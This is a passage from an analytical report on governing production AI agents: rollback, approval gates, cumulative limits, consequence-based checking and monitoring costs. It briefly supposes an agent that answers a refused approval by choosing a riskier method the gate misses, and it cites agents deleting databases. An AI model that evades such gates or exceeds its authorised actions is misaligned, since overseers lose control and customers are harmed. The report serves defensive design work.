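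Undoing actions would be harder with several agents working at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says that if their actions interleave, compensating for one agent's work may require coordinating with the others. For example, one agent might cancel an order that another has already used to schedule a delivery. The paper says existing production systems are further from being able to carry out rollback than any other part of its design.

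Actions are also easier to undo in simulated businesses than in real ones. A simulated airline cancels a booking whenever the agent calls the right tool, while a real one may refuse because the deadline has passed. The refund can also fail. Sah and colleagues list faults during compensation as possible failures, but their reported experiments cover only faults before, during and just after the original action, so they can't show what an agent does when a refund's confirmation goes missing.

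The approval gates were tested on replayed recordings, which continue unchanged after a pause, whereas a real agent would react to a refusal. It might give up, find a safer method or try a more dangerous one that the gate doesn't detect. The recordings also come from a single model that is now well behind the best ones.

Recovery rates in ordinary use are almost entirely unknown. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep running and remembering, found 27 that dealt with rollback and none that measured recovery. It proposes introducing faults, such as corrupted data, half-finished changes and expired permissions, and recording how often the system recovers, how much it loses and what resources recovery takes. A company could run these tests on a copy of its own systems. Testers could also vary how long they wait before starting the undo, because an action that is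 easy to reverse after a minute may be impossible to reverse after a month.

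## Whether layered control can serve as a template for AI agents

Most tool calls appear to be small and reversible, and undo tools and cumulative limits can contain many of the rest. People who accept this evidence can still disagree about whether layered control is a good template for agents. Some think it transfers almost unchanged. Others think it transfers only if designers assign actions to layers by consequence rather than speed. Sceptics think it fails wherever an action's effect depends on what the action means to other people, because nobody can compute a bound on that effect.

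### The case for transferring the template

The best argument for applying layered control to AI agents is that if only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a company that checks every call spends nearly all its checking effort on calls that don't need it. In O'Reilly's *Fast paths and slow paths*, the cloud engineer Varun Raj argues that checking everything also makes a system fragile, because delays build up over a long task, a fault in the checking system stops all work, and teams quietly bypass the controls. He offers no measurements, though users of Claude Code have often switched off its permission checks.

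In Raj's design, most actions take a fast path, within limits that somebody has authorised in advance and can withdraw. Actions that affect outside systems or people, touch sensitive data or use a tool in an unfamiliar way wait on a slow path for a decision. A monitoring system watches everything and usually responds to trouble by restricting what the agent may do next, for example by removing a tool.

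Although the paths are called fast and slow, this design sorts actions mainly by consequence, since a payment takes the same time to issue on either path. The sorting rule is also ambiguous. A $50 refund may be within an agent's permissions, which puts it on the fast path, but it also affects a customer, which puts it on the slow path. The article says slow paths should be rare, yet almost everything useful that a customer-service agent does affects a customer. Removing a tool after a run of bad payments also does not recover the money.

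*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) offers a much more detailed version. It divides the supervision of a company's agents into four layers and assigns an established discipline to each.

| Layer | Discipline | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Control theory | A spending cap |
| Groups of agents | Complex adaptive systems, the study of how interactions produce collective behaviour | Barriers that stop errors spreading between groups |
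| People and agents | Cybernetics, the study of regulation | Human approval for high-consequence actions only |
| All of a company's agents | Reliability engineering | Staged releases with automatic rollback |

For a single agent, the user's intent corresponds to the autopilot's heading. Logs and automatic evaluations measure how far the agent has strayed from that intent, and the agent uses the result in its next plan. If a measure of safety fails to improve within a set number of steps, a fallback program or a person takes over.

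One proposed way to measure how far an agent has strayed from its instructions is the "embedding distance" between its plan and those instructions, a number for how much two texts differ in meaning. This would give agents the measure of error they otherwise lack, but it may be a poor guide to damage, because sentences as similar as "delete the staging volume" and "delete the production volume" can have very different consequences.

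The framework also gives agents an error budget. If a company wants 99.9% of 100,000 decisions to be correct, the agents may make 100 errors, and the company reduces their independence as they use these up. This feedback is sensible when errors are similar in size. But the formula, as written, counts deleting a customer database as one error, the same as any other breach of policy.

Other parts of CASE do limit damage. For example, software between the agents and their tools enforces spending caps. The reference design describes every action that passes through this software as reversible by a compensating step. This goes too far, because the undo experiments give no reason to expect that a disclosure can be reversed this way.

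Telukunta and colleagues collected 62 documented failures of AI agents and found that 51 of them (82%) involved more than one layer of their CASE framework. This is a reason not to rely on a single kind of control, but it doesn't show whether the CASE controls reduce harm. Language models sorted most of the failures into the framework's own categories, and one of the researchers then settled disagreements. The researchers also acknowledge that their equations state conditions for good supervision without deriving results, and that some of the quantities are hard to estimate. A company that adopts CASE still has to find its own bounds, whereas an aircraft designer can calculate how far an aileron will roll the aircraft.

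The layers also differ from an aircraft's in that they separate supervision by scale, from one agent to thousands, and the framework counts time in an agent's decisions, not in seconds. Counting decisions suits software that acts at irregular intervals, but harm can continue while an agent does nothing, as it did for the rental companies that opened on Saturday without their bookings.

### Assigning actions by consequence

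In an aircraft, sorting actions by speed gives much the same result as sorting them by consequence, because the fast corrections are mostly small. An AI agent's fast actions can have large consequences. A designer who copied the aircraft's arrangement and assigned the agent's actions to layers by speed would put a nine-second database deletion in the inner loop.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) proposes three other criteria: stakes (how serious a failure would be), reversibility (how easily someone can correct it) and affordances (what the agent's design allows it to do, such as remembering earlier sessions or choosing and combining its own tools). An agent that summarises documents with a fixed set of tools needs little supervision. One that handles medical data, can delete records and picks its own tools needs automatic monitoring before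 and during each action, and across the whole task.

These are better criteria than speed, but the published examples are coarse. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, so the stakes criterion has to separate an agent that issues $5 refunds from one that wires a company's savings abroad. It counts actions through outside services with "conditional reversibility" as reversible, so the classification depends on whether the condition is met. Railway's API would have met it only after the company added a 48-hour delay.

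*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) grades calls more finely, using the details of each one, as Waghmare and Sufi do. Adding a private calendar entry is low-impact, while moving a meeting and notifying everyone invited is one tier higher. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that, judged solely by the actions available to it, an agent that works entirely alone but can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click.

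*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested sorting by consequence in a simulation. Each task had 20 tool calls, and each rule for choosing which calls to check used the same amount of computing. The checks were a second look by a program, a trial run in a sandbox for reversible changes, and human approval for irreversible ones. The paper's own rule, also called CASEL, weighs the expected harm of a call against the resources each check needs.

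| Rule | Tasks with serious harm | Calls sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Check the calls most likely to be wrong | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| Check the calls with the highest probability of error × consequence | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 8.7% |
| CASEL, with only the second look available | 15.53% | 0% |

Taking consequences into account cut serious harm by at least half, as long as strong checks were available for the calls that needed them. CASEL did slightly worse than simple multiplication but interrupted people less.

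The size of the benefit depends on the assumption that human approval removes 96% of errors. Anthropic's paid testers fell far below that rate. When Zhang and colleagues halved the effectiveness of every check, serious harm rose to 21.0% under CASEL, compared with 24.3% when checking the most likely errors. Sorting by consequence still helped, but much less, because it directs scrutiny to the right action without making that scrutiny more effective.

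### Why irreversible choices deserve delay

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it undeveloped. Waiting has extra value, even for someone who isn't averse to risk, because a developer can still build later but can't restore the wilderness after building. Henry (1974) described a similar "irreversibility effect". The OECD calls the extra value of waiting quasi-option value and says it requires an uncertain outcome, an irreversible action, and a chance to learn by waiting.

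Suppose an agent can take an action that gains 100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 100. It can first wait and learn which outcome to expect, but waiting reduces its payoff by 5.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way to undo | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 | 20 |
| Wait, then act only if the outcome is good | 0.6 × 100 − 5 | 55 |
| Act now, and undo a bad result for 5 | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 5 | 58 |

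Waiting is worth 35 more than acting if the action is irreversible, but 3 less if the action is easy to undo. This difference is the economic case for giving the two kinds of action to different layers, however fast the agent is.

If a failed undo leaves the whole loss of 100, acting first is better than waiting only when the undo works more than about 92% of the time. In the experiments on lost confirmations and cancelled bookings, the undo's success rate was often well below that.

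Waiting is also useful only if someone learns whether the action is bad. Suppose a reviewer checks the action during the delay and never refuses a good one. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the expected value is 20.4, hardly better than acting at once. If the reviewer catches 89%, as Anthropic's program did on the same commands, it is 50.6. If the reviewer approves everything, it falls to 15, because the company loses value by waiting and learns nothing.

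### A refund agent with a cumulative limit

A shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to $50, and the agent can issue 60 a minute. One night a fault makes it refund orders that nobody has complained about. The computer scientist Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, warns that an agent's mistake may take hours or days to notice. If the shop takes two days, the agent can pay out

$50 × 60 × 2,880 minutes = $8.64 million.

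Lowering the maximum for each refund would only reduce the total in proportion, because the total itself has no limit. MCAS had the same weakness before it was fixed, since it limited each adjustment but not their sum.

Now suppose the agent can pay out only $5,000 in total before a person reviews its refunds. It reaches the limit after 100 refunds, or 100 seconds. If the agent were a thousand times faster, it would reach the limit in a tenth of a second and lose the same $5,000. The rate *r* and the detection time *T* no longer matter, so the shop doesn't need a layer fast enough to keep up with the agent.

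The payment service has to enforce the limit, and all the shop's agents have to share it, since twenty agents with separate limits could lose $100,000. The reviewer also has to look at the refunds before renewing the limit, because renewing it every hour out of habit would allow another $240,000 in refunds over two days.

When Zhang and colleagues gave CASEL a budget for the total risk of unchecked actions in their simulation, serious harm rose from 7.02% to 11.82%. This is weak evidence against a refund limit, because the budget counted estimated risk, and the estimates were too low for 54% of the actions that ran unchecked. Once the budget ran out, it also directed checks to harmless actions late in the task. A refund limit counts dollars, which the payment service records exactly, but it shares that second problem, since the 101st refund has to wait even if the customer is plainly owed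 the money. If genuine refunds come to $20,000 a day, someone has to do about four reviews a day.

### Effects that depend on meaning

The same agent can also send email. Suppose it confuses two customers and tells one customer's bank that she has committed fraud. The bank may ignore the message, or it may close her account and share the accusation with other banks. The harm depends on whether people believe the message and what they do next, and the shop can't observe most of that.

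Limiting the number of emails doesn't help much, because *h* in the formula has no known maximum. Even if the agent could send only one email before each review, that one could be the accusation. A single disclosure can also be dangerous. The address on a parcel is harmless when the agent sends it to a courier, but the same line of text is dangerous if it goes to a violent former partner.

Companies routinely deal with such harm, but they can do so without anyone putting a price on all of it. An insurer that covers a newspaper against libel needs to know only the average cost of claims over many customers, and it caps what it will pay. The cap limits the insurer's loss but doesn't limit the harm to the person accused.

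A better reply is that engineers don't calculate the harm of a crash either. They limit something that comes before it, such as how far the stabiliser can move. The sceptics' position therefore depends on whether a message has a comparable property that a program can measure and restrict before anyone reads it.

### Perrow's accidents and Leveson's constraints

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the classic argument that adding layers can't make some systems safe. As *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises it, the danger comes from two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly changes others. In a system with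 both, small faults combine and spread before the operators can work out what is happening.

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow also argues that extra safeguards can create new kinds of accident, because they add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable and that people shouldn't build those where an accident would be catastrophic.

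Agents with broad access fit this description fairly well. At PocketOS, several small oversights combined in a way nobody had foreseen. With groups of agents, the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a company that can easily deploy new agents can add them faster than its staff can supervise them. Telukunta and colleagues call this the zero-touch deployment paradox. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) adds that very similar, closely connected agents may spread one another's errors faster.

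Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two properties but reject his conclusion. They argue that he considered only one remedy, redundancy, or adding spare parts and backup devices. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen its connections. For example, air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct mistakes. Designers also don't have to predict every accident, since a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing all the ways it might sink.

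This reply applies well to agents because people choose most of an agent's connections. The coding agents on GitHub that work on temporary copies are loosely coupled to the live software because someone set them up that way.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer and one of the three authors, treats safety as a problem of control. In her STAMP model, each level of an organisation imposes constraints on the level below, and an accident happens when those constraints are missing or nobody enforces them, even if no part fails. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs, the movement produced a false touchdown signal, and the software shut off the engines, as its programmers had intended it to do when it received that signal. The missing constraint was that the engines must keep running until the lander is on the ground.

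*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies Leveson's method to AI and derives each constraint by inverting a hazard. For example, if the hazard is that a patient's record reaches an outsider, the constraint is that no record may reach one. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes enforcing such constraints with information flow control, which tracks where data came from and blocks forbidden transfers. After an agent reads a patient's record, the software could refuse to send anything outside the hospital, however the agent worded the message.

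This is the measurable property that a message seemed to lack. The hospital doesn't have to know how much harm a leak would do, because it restricts where the data can go. The restriction works only on the channels it covers, and the replayed attacks showed that a web request can carry data out as easily as an email.

A false accusation is harder to prevent, because it may contain no secret data. No program can reliably enforce a rule that an agent must never accuse an innocent person, since the program would have to know who is innocent. The shop can instead take the action out of the fast loop, either by forbidding its agent to write to banks or by holding such messages until a person has checked the facts.

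The sceptics are therefore right that some actions can't be both fast and bounded. Layers can still be useful for agents, because an upper layer can restrict which actions the lower one may take at all. These restrictions make an agent less useful, though, and one whose whole job is to write to strangers about sensitive matters could do little on its own.

Constraints also weaken over time, as they did in Walkerton, Ontario, where contaminated water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had earlier closed a government testing laboratory, and nothing required the private laboratories that replaced it to report contamination to the responsible ministries. Each level of control still existed, but the information no longer reached the people who needed it. A company could repeat this mistake by giving an agent a new tool without telling the people who set the agent's limits.

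### The time that slow layers cost

Human approval delays an agent much less when it is required only for irreversible actions. People who build agents often object that slow layers defeat the purpose of a fast machine, which is a strong objection to checking everything. Suppose a task takes 1,000 calls and a person needs three minutes to answer each approval request. Approving every call would take 50 hours. If 0.8% of the calls are irreversible, which is the average rate, approving only those would take 24 minutes.

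In practice, approval gates stop more than just irreversible calls, because designers can't identify those calls perfectly and tend to err on the side of caution. To keep people from approving by reflex, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking some actions outright, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending only the rest to a person. Very fine categories make the sorting more accurate but are hard to maintain.

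An agent can sometimes keep working while a slow layer reviews one of its actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a middle tier in which the agent leaves an email in the user's drafts folder, notifies the user and carries on while the email waits. The same book suggests that software could learn from a user's habits which actions to approve automatically. That is reasonable for web searches, the book's example, but it would be dangerous for payments, because a tired user who approves everything would train the software to approve payments automatically.

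The computing power needed for automatic monitoring is also falling. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that Anthropic cut the extra computing needed for one set of safety checks from 23% to about 1%, again by checking thoroughly only what a light check had flagged. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes monitors that take microseconds per step and caught 71% of failures in 2,823 runs, with false alarms held to 5%. These monitors look for signs of trouble in the record of an agent's steps, such as loops and repeated tool errors, so they would probably miss a single false but well-written email.

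Some delay remains, and customers dislike waiting for refunds. But in the arithmetic above, waiting is still better than an irreversible action unless the delay costs more than 40, eight times the assumed cost. A company that finds waiting too expensive can instead pay to make the action reversible.

### Emergencies that need a fast, large action

A slow layer of human review doesn't help if an attacker is copying a company's files now and the person on call needs twenty minutes to wake up and log in. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers AI in software security, addresses this by comparing the time available with the time a competent person needs for a review. If there isn't enough time for a review, asking for approval is pointless, and the company must either let the program act alone or not automate the action.

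The program may act alone only within limits set in advance, and only if someone can quickly undo the action or an independent check can confirm that it is right. For example, it may block a suspicious internet address if the block expires automatically. It may disconnect a live server only if the company has tested an automatic way to restore it. These actions resemble protective trips in physical plants.

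Aircraft carriers limit emergency powers in another way. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, because there is no time to ask an officer. But as Dulac and colleagues point out, a junior sailor can't order an aircraft to land. The shop could likewise let its refund agent suspend refunds instantly at any hour but never resume them.

Limiting an emergency system to one kind of action, such as disconnecting, makes it safe only if that action is safe. The Spanish power plants that disconnected to protect themselves made the blackout worse, so emergency actions also need a cumulative limit. An attacker may also trigger these actions deliberately. For example, if ten wrong passwords lock an account, anyone who knows a customer's username can lock that customer out. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* includes exposure to such attacks among its criteria, along with consequence, reversibility,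 urgency and how easily someone can check the result.

A language model is also poorly suited to the fastest emergencies. Du and Chan conclude that the more tightly a language model is tied to a fast control loop, the weaker the available guarantees, and they rate responses within milliseconds as infeasible. An agent could instead help people write and test the emergency rules beforehand, and a conventional program could carry them out.

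The hardest emergencies require a large, irreversible action before anything can confirm that it is right. Suppose a thief takes a laptop that holds the only copy of a hospital's research data, including patients' names. Erasing it remotely would protect the patients but destroy the research, and if the report of theft were false, the research would be lost for nothing. The rules in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would not let a program make that decision alone. If the hospital had kept a second copy somewhere safe, it could let the program erase the laptop at once without losing the research.
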